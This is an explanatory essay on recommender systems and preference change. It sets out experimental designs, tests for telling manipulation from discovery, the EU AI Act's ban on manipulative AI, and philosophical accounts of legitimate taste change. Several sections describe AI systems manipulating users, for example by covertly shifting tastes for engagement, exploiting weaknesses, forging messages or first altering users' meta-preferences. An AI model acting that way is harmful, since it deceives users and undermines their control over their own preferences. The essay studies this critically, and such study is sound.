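All these comparisons assume that the feed one group receives does not affect the other group. Zheng and Zhao (2025), in *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments*, explain how this fails when a company tests a new recommender on a small fraction of its users. Let τ* be the effect of giving the new recommender to everyone, and τ(ρ) the effect measured when a fraction ρ of users have it. The bias is then

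$$\text{Bias}(\rho) = \tau(\rho) - \tau^{*}$$

If 1% of a music service's listeners get a new recommender, the other 99% still produce most of the data that trains the new one. Musicians keep making whatever the old system promotes, and a track that the new system promotes may never become popular enough to spread. The experiment therefore tends to understate the effect the new system would have if every listener used it.

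Zheng and Zhao, who work at the games platform Roblox, report that a new thumbnail design had no significant effect in tests, but the company measured an improvement after launching it, possibly because creators had by then adapted their images. Changes to the ranking formula also appeared to have a larger effect after launch than before. Zheng and Zhao give no figures, and a before-and-after comparison can also reflect the effects of other changes. But the mechanism is plausible, and it applies to tastes as well as clicks, because a new recommender trained on the old one's data may push listeners in the same direction.

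The random feed on TipTop largely avoids this problem. Random weights are not learned from anyone's data, users rarely follow each other, and a change affecting 1% of users gives creators little reason to alter what they make. The experiment therefore cannot show what people would come to like if every feed became random and creators responded.

Zheng and Zhao recommend training each version only on data from its own group, with equal numbers of users in each, because a model with less data will usually make worse recommendations. This separation takes a lot of resources, so they also suggest a less demanding check, which is to expand the new version in stages, including one with half of all users, and see whether the measured effect grows. Even with separate models, the groups still share the same musicians and popularity charts, and friends in different groups can still recommend music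 to each other.

### An experiment that could separate the explanations

To find out how the jazz listener's service affects taste, researchers would start with people who had just signed up, because long-standing users have already had years of recommendations. They would randomly assign these people to four equal groups. The first would have the service's recommender for six months, and the second would have a random feed for the same period. The third would switch from the recommender to the random feed after three months, and the fourth would switch from the random feed to the recommender. This would show the effects of adding and removing the recommender among people who had not chosen their starting feed. Each group with a recommender would need its own model.

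The researchers would measure taste away from the service. Every few weeks, they would ask each person how much they expected to enjoy some unfamiliar tracks, described only by genre, then play the tracks and ask for ratings. The expected enjoyment measures belief, and the ratings after listening are a better measure of taste. The tracks should come from a fixed pool and be presented without predicted ratings. Nobody should hear the same track twice, because the test could make it familiar. The researchers would also need to ask what people were listening to elsewhere.

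For the following three months, everyone would get the same varied feed. This is the withdrawal phase, and nothing in it should be personalized, because a personalized feed would carry over what the service had learned about each group. The pattern of results would then point to an explanation:

| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Clicks differ between groups, but ratings of the test tracks do not. | Only the slates differed. |
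| The service predicts clicks better over time, but ratings of the test tracks stay the same. | The system learned. |
| All the groups move towards jazz together. | People matured, or something happened outside the service. |
| The recommender group rates jazz higher, then falls back during withdrawal. | Jazz had become familiar. |
| The recommender group expects to enjoy jazz more, and the random group catches up once it has heard enough. | People discovered that they like jazz. |
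| The recommender group still rates jazz higher long after everyone has had the same feed. | The recommender caused a lasting change in taste. |

Real results would be messier than this, and ratings alone would not show whether a lasting change came about through objectionable means.

The most serious practical problem would be people dropping out, because random feeds are dull. Suppose two groups start with 1,000 people each, and 900 finish with the recommender but only 800 with the random feed. If everyone who would tolerate the random feed would also have stayed with the recommender, then 100 of the 900 would have left on a random feed, but the researchers cannot tell which 100. To calculate Lee bounds, they drop the 100 of the 900 with the highest jazz ratings, which gives the lowest possible estimate of the effect. Then they put those people back and drop the 100 with the lowest ratings,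 which gives the highest possible estimate.

If ratings are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and the groups differ by 0.35, the bounds are about 0.14 and 0.56, so the recommender increased the taste for jazz. If the groups differ by only 0.10, the bounds are −0.11 and 0.31, and even the direction of the effect is uncertain. About 1,600 people in each group would be enough to detect a difference of 0.10 if nobody dropped out. A larger experiment would reduce the random error but not narrow the bounds. The researchers would do better to spend the money on persuading people who left the service to return for the listening tests.

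## Judging whether a shift was manipulation, learning or discovery

Suppose an experiment shows that the service changed the jazz listener's taste, with an induced shift of 0.35 relative to a random feed. Discovery, familiarity, growing experience and manipulation could each produce a shift of that size, so an investigator has to look at how the change came about.

### Three people who came to love jazz

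The researcher Nora Ammann illustrates the problem with three people who all end up loving jazz. Daniel dozed through parts of a concert but suspected he was missing something, so he spent weeks listening attentively and came to appreciate the music. Elsa joined a cult that venerates jazz and uses psychological techniques and drugs to make its members love it. Finley had no view of jazz until a content recommender supplied a stream of videos about it. Within weeks, Finley was going to jazz concerts and reading books about it.

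Most people would accept Daniel's change and object to Elsa's, although both now love jazz. Ammann concludes that whether a change is legitimate depends on the process behind it, and that we can judge the process without deciding whether it is good to love jazz. Ammann proposes self-determination as the criterion, meaning how far the person directed the change and could have slowed, halted or redirected it. Daniel could have stopped at any point. Elsa may have chosen her first meeting freely, but the cult then undermined her ability to leave.

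Ammann finds Finley's case neither clearly legitimate nor clearly illegitimate. Finley never set out to appreciate jazz, the company's financial interests shaped the recommendations, and such platforms can encourage compulsive use. But nobody drugged or coerced Finley. Ammann accepts that self-determination does not settle every case, and the jazz listener is much more like Finley than like Elsa. Six more specific tests can help, though each sometimes misses manipulation and sometimes flags innocent changes.

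### Does the taste survive more information and more music?

If the listener has discovered a real liking for jazz, further information should not remove it. An investigator could play them unfamiliar tracks from many genres, explain how the service chose their music, and measure the gap between their jazz and pop ratings again. The test draws on theories of idealized preferences. Franklin and colleagues describe these as the preferences a person would have with full information, time to reflect and no pressure. The test needs ratings of tracks the service did not choose. It also needs an accurate account of the service's choices, which usually only the company can supply.

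Information about the recommender can matter as much as information about the music. *Recommended Selves* (Brown, 2026), a philosophical paper on recommenders and authenticity, describes a hypothetical progressive Muslim woman, Farah, whose feed fills with content for conservative Muslim women. She concludes that she must be behaving like a conservative and starts to avoid her conservative relatives. In fact, the system chose the content mainly because she lives in Whitechapel, a part of London with many Muslim residents. If she had known this, she would have had no reason to change anything. The jazz listener might likewise take a page full of jazz as evidence that they are a jazz person and begin to act like one.

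Elsa could easily pass this test, because she might still love jazz after hearing every other kind of music and learning exactly what the cult did to her. A change that involved no manipulation can also fail the test, because hearing a wide sample of music itself influences what a person likes. Under the mere exposure rule with γ at 0.1, hearing 20 tracks that have nothing in common with jazz would remove 88% of a liking for jazz that had grown through familiarity.

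The standard of calm, informed judgement is also open to dispute. Franklin and colleagues point out that wanting to be guided by such judgement is a meta-preference, and that some people feel their true preferences emerge in more emotional moments. For example, someone who loves jazz in a crowded club need not accept that the ratings they give in a quiet testing room better reflect their true preferences.

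### Does the taste last after the recommender has gone?

A withdrawal phase, in which everyone gets the same feed for several months, helps to separate discovery from familiarity, because a user who has discovered a taste for jazz should still like it after the recommender stops promoting it. But it is poor at detecting manipulation, because a liking that fades may have come from familiarity without any manipulation, and one instilled by thorough indoctrination can last for decades.

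A lasting change in taste supports a claim of discovery, but it also makes any harm worse. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that the European Commission considers duration and reversibility when it assesses whether manipulation by an AI system has caused significant harm. A lasting change should therefore count in the service's favour only if there is other evidence that the listener is better off with the new taste, or at least glad to have it.

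### Did the listener want the change?

Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, argue that welcome shifts can be separated from unwelcome ones only by knowing users' meta-preferences, meaning their preferences about how their own preferences change. Causal analysis can show that a recommender changed someone, but not whether that person likes the change, as some users do. They criticise the proposal to penalise departures from a random-feed baseline because it ignores what users think of the change.

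They distinguish several kinds of meta-preference. Someone with a guilty pleasure enjoys a film and wishes they didn't, though they may be content to keep enjoying it. One of the two researchers dislikes mushrooms but wants to start liking them, which is a preference about a future taste. People also have preferences about how their tastes change. A listener might be happy to pick up a taste for jazz from a friend but object to picking it up from advertising disguised as a playlist.

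To collect such evidence, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, suggest asking people beforehand what they want, such as how much time they would like to spend on Facebook next month. After a change, a platform could ask whether they approve of it. There are four possible combinations:

| | Glad of the change afterwards | Sorry about it afterwards |
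|---|---|---|
| **Wanted it beforehand** | Daniel, who set out to appreciate jazz | Someone who worked at liking opera and now resents what the tickets cost |
| **Had no wish for it beforehand** | Someone who made a discovery, or someone whose indoctrination succeeded | Someone who has picked up a taste for celebrity gossip and would rather be without it |

Clicks and viewing time are a poor substitute for asking users what they want. Brown describes a person who stops at a video for twelve seconds. They may enjoy such videos, think them a waste of time, be watching out of hatred, or have looked up to talk to their spouse.

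Better evidence comes from people who restrict themselves. Brown cites an experiment in which Allcott, Gentzkow and Song let people set limits on their phone use that were hard to override. Without being paid to, 78% set binding limits and kept using them into the final weeks. Screen time fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. These people evidently wanted to use their phones less than they did. This is evidence of an unwanted habit, but it does not show that any app had changed their tastes.

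A shift can count as discovery even if the user had no prior wish for it. Brown argues that authenticity involves understanding oneself as well as acting on desires one endorses, and that a recommender can help with this. The BBC journalist Ellie House, for example, could hardly have asked in advance to realise that she was bisexual. She realised it after Netflix kept recommending series with lesbian storylines and bisexual characters, and Spotify suggested a playlist it described as "sapphic".

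A change can also be manipulative even if the person wanted it and remains glad of it. Suppose a supporter of a political party hopes to become more committed, and a service makes them so by showing them invented stories about the other side. They might well object to the method if they knew about it. Investigators should therefore ask about the method separately from whether the person welcomes the change.

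### What if the influence also produced the approval?

Elsa would probably say that she is glad the cult taught her to love jazz. An influence that can change someone's taste may also change their opinion of that taste, so their later approval may be very weak evidence that they weren't manipulated. Ashton and Franklin concede that a system could first change people's meta-preferences and then shift their tastes with apparent permission, but they do not know how easy this would be.

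One argument is that meta-preferences are more stable than preferences. A nearby fast-food restaurant may change what someone wants for lunch, but it will not change their wish to be healthy. This argument is less reassuring for a service that someone uses every day for years, which might change their meta-preferences too.

Another response is to rely on what people said before the influence began. The service cannot have produced the answers a listener gave when signing up, so those answers deserve more weight than later ones. However, they cannot cover discoveries nobody foresaw.

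Researchers could also use the random-feed group from their experiment, which started with the same meta-preferences on average as the recommender group. They could describe the shift to both groups, including how it came about, and ask people whether they would accept it. Suppose 80% of the recommender group approve and 50% of the random-feed group do. The recommender would have raised approval by 30 percentage points, but it may have done so either by distorting people's judgement or by letting them hear good jazz. To help tell which, researchers could have both groups listen to the same varied music for several months. The difference should shrink if it came from knowledge, so a difference that remained would support the objection.

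Regret is more informative than approval. A service that profits from new tastes will usually profit more if people are content with them, so manipulation and discovery can both produce approval. Regret is much harder to explain if the person had discovered something they really liked.

The objection is right that approval cannot prove a change legitimate, but it does not show that the change was manipulative either. Daniel's weeks of listening produced his approval, but education also shapes people's idea of what is worth knowing, and many are glad of it. If anything can distinguish such cases, it is evidence about the method that produced the change.

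### Did the system gain from the change itself?

Carroll, Chan and colleagues find that definitions of manipulation draw on four ideas: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. Incentives and intent concern whether a system changed someone because doing so raised the system's score.

Any music service gains when people play more music, so the test has to isolate the part of the gain that comes from the change in taste. On the video site imagined earlier, showing the user chess every day got 39 clicks over 90 days, and showing comedy every day got 27. If the user's taste for chess could not grow, showing chess every day would get only 9 clicks. The other 30 come from the shift, and without them a system trained on the 90-day total would choose comedy.

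Engineers could run this test on a music service by training a second copy of the recommender on simulated listeners whose tastes never change, then comparing how much jazz the two copies play. The test requires access to the training process and a realistic simulation of how tastes change, which is hard to build.

Carroll, Chan and colleagues say a system has intent if it can be understood as planning how its behaviour will affect some objective. They do not claim that it has a mind. Without this condition, a single harmful action that a system tried at random during training could count as manipulation. One criterion they discuss, proposed by Ashton, requires that the system had alternatives, can observe the result, foresaw it and benefits from it. The jazz service easily meets three of these requirements: it could have played pop, its profile of the listener records the growing taste for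 jazz, and it gets more plays. Foresight is harder to establish, because many systems learn which action scores best without an explicit model of why.

An incentive is not sufficient for manipulation, since a system may never act on it. Carroll, Chan and colleagues argue that it is not necessary either, because an untrained system could manipulate someone by chance. A test based on incentives would therefore clear a myopic recommender that radicalizes people as a by-product of maximizing the next click, since it gains nothing in training from the shift. The same test would flag a good maths tutoring system that orders exercises to improve students' results, because it has an incentive, by design, to change what they believe. Evidence that a system gains from a shift is a reason to investigate its method more closely, but it cannot establish manipulation.

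### Was the influence hidden?

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum's widely used account defines manipulation as covertly influencing people's decisions by exploiting their vulnerabilities. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), a paper about chatbots, still defines AI manipulation as covertly steering users towards an objective they cannot see. The rationale is that people cannot consent to an influence they don't notice, and may fail to resist it.

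Carroll, Chan and colleagues think that covertness is probably necessary for manipulation. In their view, influencing someone who knows about it and agrees is persuasion, and influencing someone who knows but does not agree is coercion. Ashton and Franklin disagree, arguing that people can be manipulated even when they know about the influence and understand how it works.

Ashton and Franklin have the stronger argument here. Carroll, Chan and colleagues themselves describe a recommender that leads people into a long video series and exploits the sunk cost fallacy, the tendency to continue with something because one has already spent time on it. A viewer could recognise the trick at episode 12 and still watch episode 13. It would be odd to call that coercion, because the viewer can switch the series off.

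Judging by covertness also makes too many innocent recommendations look suspect. Most users know that a recommender exists, but not how it chooses items or what the company trained it to do. Carroll, Chan and colleagues doubt that there is a general answer to which kinds of ignorance should count. House did not know why Netflix was recommending those series to her, yet they helped her understand herself. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) sensibly treats covertness as a good proxy for manipulation, because the two tend to increase together, but warns that relying on it can backfire.

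Asking users whether they noticed an influence is unreliable, because people tend to agree with whatever a question suggests. An investigator could instead ask them to predict what a music service will play next, or to pick the real reason for a recommendation from a list. The company could also tell a random half of its new jazz fans why it has been playing them jazz. If the taste fades only in that half, it probably depended on their not knowing the reason.

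The explanation has to be specific. Brown points out that telling people "users like you" enjoyed something is useless without saying whether those users are similar in behaviour or location.

### Could the listener have stopped or redirected it?

This test comes directly from Ammann's idea of self-determination. If the listener could easily have turned away from jazz but kept listening, the change was at least partly their own. An investigator can ask the recommender for less jazz and see how quickly the slates change. They also need to know how many users know the control exists. Some parts of a service may respond faster than others, as with the YouTube bots, whose sidebars adjusted sooner than their homepages.

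A working control does not prove much if nobody uses it. Brown cites a finding that many users see no value in the controls they have. Finley could have closed the app on any evening but had no particular reason to. A service that exploited people's weaknesses could pass this test by offering a button that hardly anyone pressed.

An innocent change can fail a test that requires the freedom to turn back, because people sometimes choose to give up that freedom. The people who set binding limits on their phones did so deliberately. One reader replied to Ammann that a person might reasonably endorse a change they could not interrupt, and gave the example of crossing a hanging bridge on which it is dangerous to stop halfway.

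Giving users more control can also reduce discovery. Brown worries that if House had controlled her feeds closely enough, she would never have seen the playlist that made her think. As a partial solution, Brown suggests that services tell users which groups they seem to resemble and ask whether they want more of what those groups enjoy. A music service could tell the listener that people who finish the same instrumental tracks often like jazz, then ask whether the listener wants to try some.

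### Harm and the European ban

Harm to the listener is not part of any of the six tests. Manipulation can have good results. Carroll, Chan and colleagues give the example of changing the default on organ donor forms, which works because people seldom bother to choose another option. They also warn that any line between harmful and harmless shifts will depend on contested values, especially when the shifts are political. For these reasons, an investigator can leave harm out of the definition of manipulation. Legislators have more reason to include it, since a ban on all deliberate influence would cover the maths tutor.

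The European Union's AI Act takes that approach. The European Commission's *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* break down the ban on harmful manipulation, in Article 5(1)(a), into four conditions. All of them must hold:

1. Someone places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system deploys subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
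3. The techniques aim to distort people's behaviour materially, or have that effect. They must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, so that people decide something they otherwise would not have.
4. The distorted behaviour causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

The Commission gives fairly clear answers to several of the disputed questions. The ban can cover manipulation that nobody intended, and the Commission cites Carroll, Chan and colleagues for the point that a system can learn manipulative techniques from its training data. Incidental manipulation falls outside the ban if the provider has taken suitable precautions. The ban can apply even when people are aware of the influence, if they cannot control or resist it. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the Commission suggests that providers can stay within lawful persuasion by being transparent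 and giving users suitable controls. None of the four conditions concerns whether the person wanted the change or approved of it later.

The ban protects people's decisions more than their tastes. The guidelines mention the formation of values and opinions, but a change of taste breaches Article 5(1)(a) only if it leads to a decision that causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm. Deciding to play more jazz does no such harm, so the service could have deliberately manipulated the listener without breaking this rule. The Future of Privacy Forum also reports that one of the Commission's examples of acceptable influence is a music platform that detects users' moods and recommends songs to match, while avoiding too much depressing music. Complying with Article 5 therefore does not show that a company's effects on taste are legitimate.

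The original prohibitions in Article 5 have applied since 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. The Commission published its guidelines two days later, and they have been available in all official EU languages since 29 July 2025. They are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the ban authoritatively. Breaches can cost a company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The latest addition to Article 5, which took effect on 2 December 2026, bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*), so it does not apply to the jazz listener's case.

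### Applying the tests to the jazz listener

The tests measure different things, so adding up passes and failures would be misleading. To conclude that a shift was manipulation, we need evidence of a fault in the method, such as deception, the exploitation of a weakness or a blocked exit. The system's gain and the listener's regret can strengthen that evidence but not replace it. If a taste persists after the listener gets more information and loses the recommender, that supports discovery, though Elsa's taste might also persist after both.

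The findings in the table are invented. Together they suggest that the listener discovered a liking for jazz, and that the service made this happen sooner and profited from it. The service explained its choices badly, but there is no sign that the change depended on the poor explanations. The strongest evidence for discovery is that similar listeners in the random-feed group ended up with almost the same taste once they had heard enough music.

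| Test | Finding | What it supports | What would have suggested manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| More information and more music | After 60 unfamiliar tracks from six genres and an honest account of the service's choices, the gap is −0.05. | Discovery, or another settled liking | The taste fades when the listener learns that the service had inflated its predicted ratings for jazz. |
| Withdrawal | After three months on the same varied feed, the listener's gap is still −0.05. Similar listeners from the random-feed group have moved from −0.35 to −0.10. | Discovery that the service brought forward | Nothing on its own, because a taste can fade or last for innocent reasons. |
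| Wish and approval | The listener asked for more variety at sign-up and is now glad to like jazz. Most of the random-feed group would accept the same change by the same method. | A legitimate change, though the later approval counts for little | The listener regrets the change, or people object once they know the method. |
| Gain from the shift | The listener plays 15% more music. A copy of the system trained on simulated listeners with fixed tastes fills 35% of its slates with jazz instead of 60%. | Manipulation and profitable discovery equally | The service keeps adding jazz because it raises playing time, even as the listener reports enjoying it less. |
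| Hidden influence | The playlists say only "Made for you", and the listener cannot guess why they contain jazz. Telling a random half of similar listeners the reason does not change their taste. | Poor explanation, but no sign that the shift depended on it | The taste fades only among the listeners who learn the reason. |
| Stopping or redirecting | The listener knows about the "less like this" button, which cuts jazz from 60% to 15% of the slates within a week. | A change that the listener could have stopped | The button does nothing, or the jazz returns a few days later. |

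## Whether any fact settles which changes are legitimate

Two people could accept every finding about the jazz listener and still disagree about whether the change in taste was legitimate. One might think that a service may widen people's tastes as long as it doesn't deceive them. The other might think that a company should never change what people love in order to earn more from them. More listening tests would not settle this, because they disagree about what a company may do.

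### Two kinds of ground truth

Anyone judging preference shifts lacks ground truth (known right answers to check a method against) about both what a person prefers and which changes to those preferences are acceptable. Better data, such as complete slates, random tracks and repeated ratings, helps with the first question by shrinking the margin of error around the jazz gap. But no amount of such data shows, on its own, which changes are acceptable.

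*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) argues that when people's moral preferences change while an AI system is learning from them, the system should follow legitimate changes and might ignore illegitimate ones. Telling them apart, it argues, requires understanding the mechanism behind each change. For example, a later answer may deserve more weight if it reflects a well-formed preference, and less if the person did not deliberate over all the information. Experiments could show how much someone deliberated, but not that deliberation is the reason an answer deserves more weight.

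Knowing someone's taste perfectly would not settle which changes are legitimate either. Suppose a listener was always going to love jazz after hearing enough of it, and the service got them to listen by forging messages from their friends. The new taste would suit them, but the service would have deceived them into it. Daniel, who listened attentively for weeks until he appreciated jazz, may have built a taste he never had before, but few people would object.

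### Bob and the conspiracy theories

An example from Carroll, Foote and colleagues shows how much remains open even when we know every preference a person has or could have. An AI system can expose Bob to conspiracy theories or do nothing. Exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and doing nothing returns him to his natural outlook. He rates the two actions as follows:

| Bob's outlook | System does nothing | System exposes Bob |
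|---|---|---|
| Natural | +10 | −100 |
| Conspiracy theorist | −100 | +100 |

Each row covers every moment, including those when Bob has the other outlook. Natural Bob wants the system never to show him conspiracy theories, even if he becomes a believer, while the conspiracy theorist wants it always to show them, even if he stops believing.

For one policy π to be best by both sets of preferences, it would have to do at least as well as every alternative policy π′ under each outlook θ that Bob could come to have:

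$$EU_\theta(\pi) \ge EU_\theta(\pi') \quad \text{for every } \pi' \text{ and every } \theta$$

Here *EU* is a policy's expected total rating over *H* steps if outlook θ rates every step. No policy satisfies the condition for both outlooks, because one requires constant exposure and the other requires none. Carroll, Foote and colleagues call such a case normatively ambiguous.

One compromise is to let Bob rate each moment by the outlook he has at the time, then add up the ratings. The first exposure scores −100, because natural Bob rates it, and each later one scores +100. Over *H* steps, constant exposure therefore scores −100 + 100(*H* − 1), while doing nothing scores 10*H*. Doing nothing scores higher over two steps, by 20 to 0. Exposure scores higher over three, by 100 to 30, and its lead keeps growing, so by this standard the system should turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist whenever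 there are three or more steps.

The sum treats a point from one outlook as worth the same as a point from the other. If we divide the conspiracy theorist's ratings by ten, constant exposure scores 10*H* − 110 and never catches up. Bob's choices under each outlook can show how he ranks the actions at that time, but not how many points on one scale equal a point on the other. Rescaling does not remove the ambiguity, though, since each outlook still favours the same policy as before.

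Someone might reply that natural Bob's −100 is too mild if he dreads spending years as a conspiracy theorist, and that he could lower his rating until the sum no longer favored changing him. Carroll, Foote and colleagues answer that the conspiracy theorist could then raise his own ratings until the sum favored the change again, and that this back-and-forth would never end.

### The same numbers with a different story

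Suppose Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out, which energizes her, or leave her alone. When she is tired, she rates being left alone at +10 and a nudge at −100. When she is energized, she rates being left alone at −100 and a nudge at +100, and she wants the trainer to nudge her even when she is tired and won't welcome it.

Diana's case is mathematically identical to Bob's, but the influence can look desirable. Many people who would protect natural Bob from the conspiracy theories would side with energized Diana. A test that uses only the ratings, the actions and their effects gives the same result in both cases, so it is wrong about one of them if the right verdicts differ. The same applies to a test based only on the size of an induced shift.

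This argument is convincing only to people who judge the two stories differently. Someone who would leave Diana on the couch, out of respect for what she wants at the time, can apply the same rule to both stories.

Another possible reply is that the numbers omit facts that matter, such as that the conspiracy theories are false and that exercise improves health. Carroll, Foote and colleagues concede that their result partly relies on an incomplete description, but they doubt that anyone could include everything relevant in practice. A designer could add truth and health to the inputs, but would first have to decide that they matter, and how much they matter compared with Diana's wish for peace and quiet. Someone has to choose a standard before a formal test can apply it consistently and reveal its consequences.

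### What a person truly wants, or would want if informed

If each person had one true taste, a change in their preferences would be a correction or a distortion depending on whether it moved them toward that taste or away from it. The assumption of one true taste is the natural extension of Plott's hypothesis that practice reveals the preferences people already have. George Stigler and Gary Becker defended a strong version in 1977, arguing that economists should explain behaviour without assuming that tastes change over time or differ between people.

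The best argument for this view is that an apparent change of taste is often a new way of pursuing a goal the person already had. Kanwal and Tran cite research in which people keep their goals while replacing the actions they use to reach them. The jazz listener may always have wanted music that helps them concentrate and found that jazz does this better than pop.

Stigler and Becker's position can also be read as advice about method, to assume fixed tastes because this makes theories simpler. That advice does not establish any fact about a person's true taste. Even if such a fact exists, Carroll, Foote and colleagues doubt that anyone could recover it from behaviour, because doing so requires knowing which choices are mistakes. For example, a listener who skips jazz may dislike it or may wrongly expect to dislike it.

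A related proposal is to ask what the person would want with full information. The philosopher Richard Brandt described the ideal judge as "fully informed and vividly imaginative, impartial, in a calm frame of mind". This standard works well for Bob. If his love of conspiracy theories depends on false beliefs, accurate information should remove it, so the ratings he gives as a conspiracy theorist carry less authority. The standard is less helpful for Diana, who may know all the relevant facts about exercise whether she is tired or energized.

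Nobody can become fully informed, and with music there may be no single informed taste. Under the mere exposure rule, a listener who worked through the world's music and heard the jazz last would end up fonder of it than one who heard it first, even though both had heard everything. The proposal is more useful for smaller questions, such as whether a taste depends on a particular falsehood that an investigator could correct.

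### Contentment that reflects deprivation

In the fable, a fox who cannot reach some grapes decides that they are sour. Jon Elster, in *Sour Grapes* (1983), calls this an adaptive preference, one that people form by adjusting what they want to what they can get. If satisfying wants were all that mattered, excluding the fox from the grapes would do him no harm. But he thinks they are sour only because he expects to be excluded, so his opinion of them cannot justify excluding him. The preface to a later edition adds that if preferences adapted without limit, any policy would satisfy them, so the aim of satisfying them would give no guidance.

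Elster objects to how the preference arose, while Sen (1985), in *The Standard of Living*, looks at the life the person leads. Sen imagines someone who is poor, exploited, overworked and ill, but whom religion, propaganda or cultural pressure has made content. He accepts that happiness is valuable but denies that it is the only thing of value, because a life full of deprivation cannot amount to a high standard of living. He also distinguishes being content from valuing, since a person can learn to be happy without something and still value it.

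Nussbaum (2001), in *Adaptive preferences and women's options*, defends a list of central capabilities that political principles should secure for everyone. The list includes things that many women have not wanted for themselves, which invites the charge of paternalism. Nussbaum replies in part that the goal is to make people able to do these things, and they can then choose not to. This is a good reply to the charge of forcing a way of life on people, but it does not remove the need for a standard. Nussbaum acknowledges that the idea of choice behind the list is itself normative and does not match how many people reason.

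Recommender users may stop wanting what they can't get, like the fox with the grapes. In a 2022 simulation by Carroll and colleagues, users tended to adopt preferences that they expected future slates to satisfy. A listener whose service rarely offers long instrumental pieces might stop wanting them and report being perfectly satisfied. The service could make such pieces easy to find for a few months and see whether the listener's interest returns.

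Sen's and Nussbaum's concerns hardly apply to that listener, because hearing few long instrumental pieces is not a deprivation. Their concerns would matter much more if a feed had led someone to give up on finishing school and be content about it.

### Earlier and later selves with different standards

The philosopher L. A. Paul studies transformative experiences, such as having a first child. People cannot fully know beforehand what these are like, and the experience can change what they care about. More information cannot solve this problem, because some of it is available only to the person they would become, whose judgement is in question. As Carroll, Foote and colleagues explain, Edna Ullmann-Margalit had already questioned whether anyone can choose rationally in such cases, since the decision changes the basis for the person's reasoning.

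Always trusting a person's earlier self, or always trusting the later one, does not work well. Carroll, Foote and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man called Derek has a great ambition to be a poet but would hate being one if an AI assistant motivated him to become one. Trusting the earlier self would keep Derek writing poetry in misery, while trusting the later self would spare him that but would also mean approving of turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist.

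Richard Pettigrew proposes a weighted average of what the different selves want. Suppose we rate Bob's policies step by step and give the conspiracy theorist a weight of *w* and natural Bob the rest. Natural Bob prefers doing nothing by 110 points a step, and the conspiracy theorist prefers exposure by 200. Exposure wins if

$$200w > 110(1-w), \quad\text{or}\quad w > 0.35$$

A judge who gives the conspiracy theorist 30% of the weight will protect Bob, and one who gives him 40% will not. The method is useful because it makes this disagreement precise, but we cannot determine which weight to use by measuring Bob.

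Agnes Callard's *Aspiration* (2018) argues that people can rationally work towards a value they do not yet fully grasp, expecting to understand it better as they go. Daniel did this when he suspected that he was missing something in jazz. He was trying to acquire the different standards that he later held. Carroll, Foote and colleagues group Callard with Paul as denying that people have a rational basis for decisions that change the self, but she argues that they can have one.

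A user's aspiration to change is a reason to accept the change, but the lack of one is not a reason to reject it. The jazz listener asked for more variety when signing up, a much vaguer wish than Daniel's, and many good discoveries follow no wish at all. Manipulation can also produce an aspiration, as when a cult persuades a recruit to long for membership.

### If there was no earlier taste

Each proposal so far depends on finding a preference that could serve as the standard, whether a true one, an informed one, or one held by an earlier or later self. But if people construct their preferences as they go, there may have been no fact about the listener's taste for jazz before they tried it. Kanwal and Tran report that the order of questions can affect the answers, so a sign-up form that lists jazz first might even help create the interest it records.

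If that is right, nobody can define manipulation as pulling people away from their real tastes. Kanwal and Tran propose judging how preferences develop over time, including whether the changes rest on good information, whether people endorse them on reflection, and whether the system limits manipulation. They point out that societies already shape preferences on purpose, for example through moral education and efforts to reduce smoking.

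These examples show that shaping preferences can be acceptable, but not why. Kanwal and Tran describe such efforts as a response to "distorted preferences", and a preference can only be distorted relative to some standard. Health or agency could be that standard, but choosing either would rely on a view about what is good for people, not on the finding that they construct their preferences.

The view also fits a newcomer to jazz better than a professional jazz pianist, whose taste is settled before anyone asks about it. Even for the newcomer, it removes only the complaint that an existing taste was distorted. Forging messages from a listener's friends is deceptive even if the listener had no prior taste.

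### Satisfying people by changing what they want

A service can please people by finding what they like or by getting them to like what it has. In *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)*, Zinke asks whether the second method is ever morally good. Preference utilitarians hold that the right action is the one that satisfies preferences most overall. The question is awkward for them because their theory does not favour either method.

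Zinke gives two cases in which changing a preference seems right. In the first, Ann is a teenager who longs to be a pop star but has a terrible voice that no lessons could fix. A loving parent might interest her in painting, sport or punk music instead. In the second, Ann is older and wants a honeymoon in the mountains, while her partner Ben wants one by the sea. They can afford only one trip and want to take it together, so both can be satisfied only if at least one of them changes their preference.

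Zinke imagines a preference adjustment machine that deletes every unsatisfied preference and makes people want, as strongly as possible, whatever is already the case. If the last dinosaur died on a Tuesday, for example, they will be delighted that it did. Everyone plugged into the machine is as satisfied as possible, yet Zinke thinks many people would find it wrong to plug everyone in. Parfit had described a milder version, in which someone injects you with an addictive drug and promises you a lifetime's supply. You then wake every morning with a strong desire for the drug, which you can satisfy at once.

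People's meta-preferences, such as the wish to keep their current preferences, protect them only if we have some reason to give the original meta-preferences priority. Zinke argues that a machine could change that wish first, and changing their other preferences would then no longer violate it.

Zinke considers a rule that we should satisfy people's existing preferences first, and change them only if that is impossible. The rule permits helping Ann and forbids the machine. But a preference utilitarian has no grounds for it, because the reasons behind it seem to be about autonomy or people's authorship of their own preferences.

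The rule appears to count against the service in the jazz listener's case, because the service could have gone on playing pop. A reading that strict would stop a service from developing anyone's taste while their old favourites were still available. Zinke's version is less strict, because the existing preferences it protects are those the person would have after careful, informed thought. If these already favoured jazz, playing jazz satisfied them. The rule therefore relies on the idea of an informed taste and shares that idea's difficulties.

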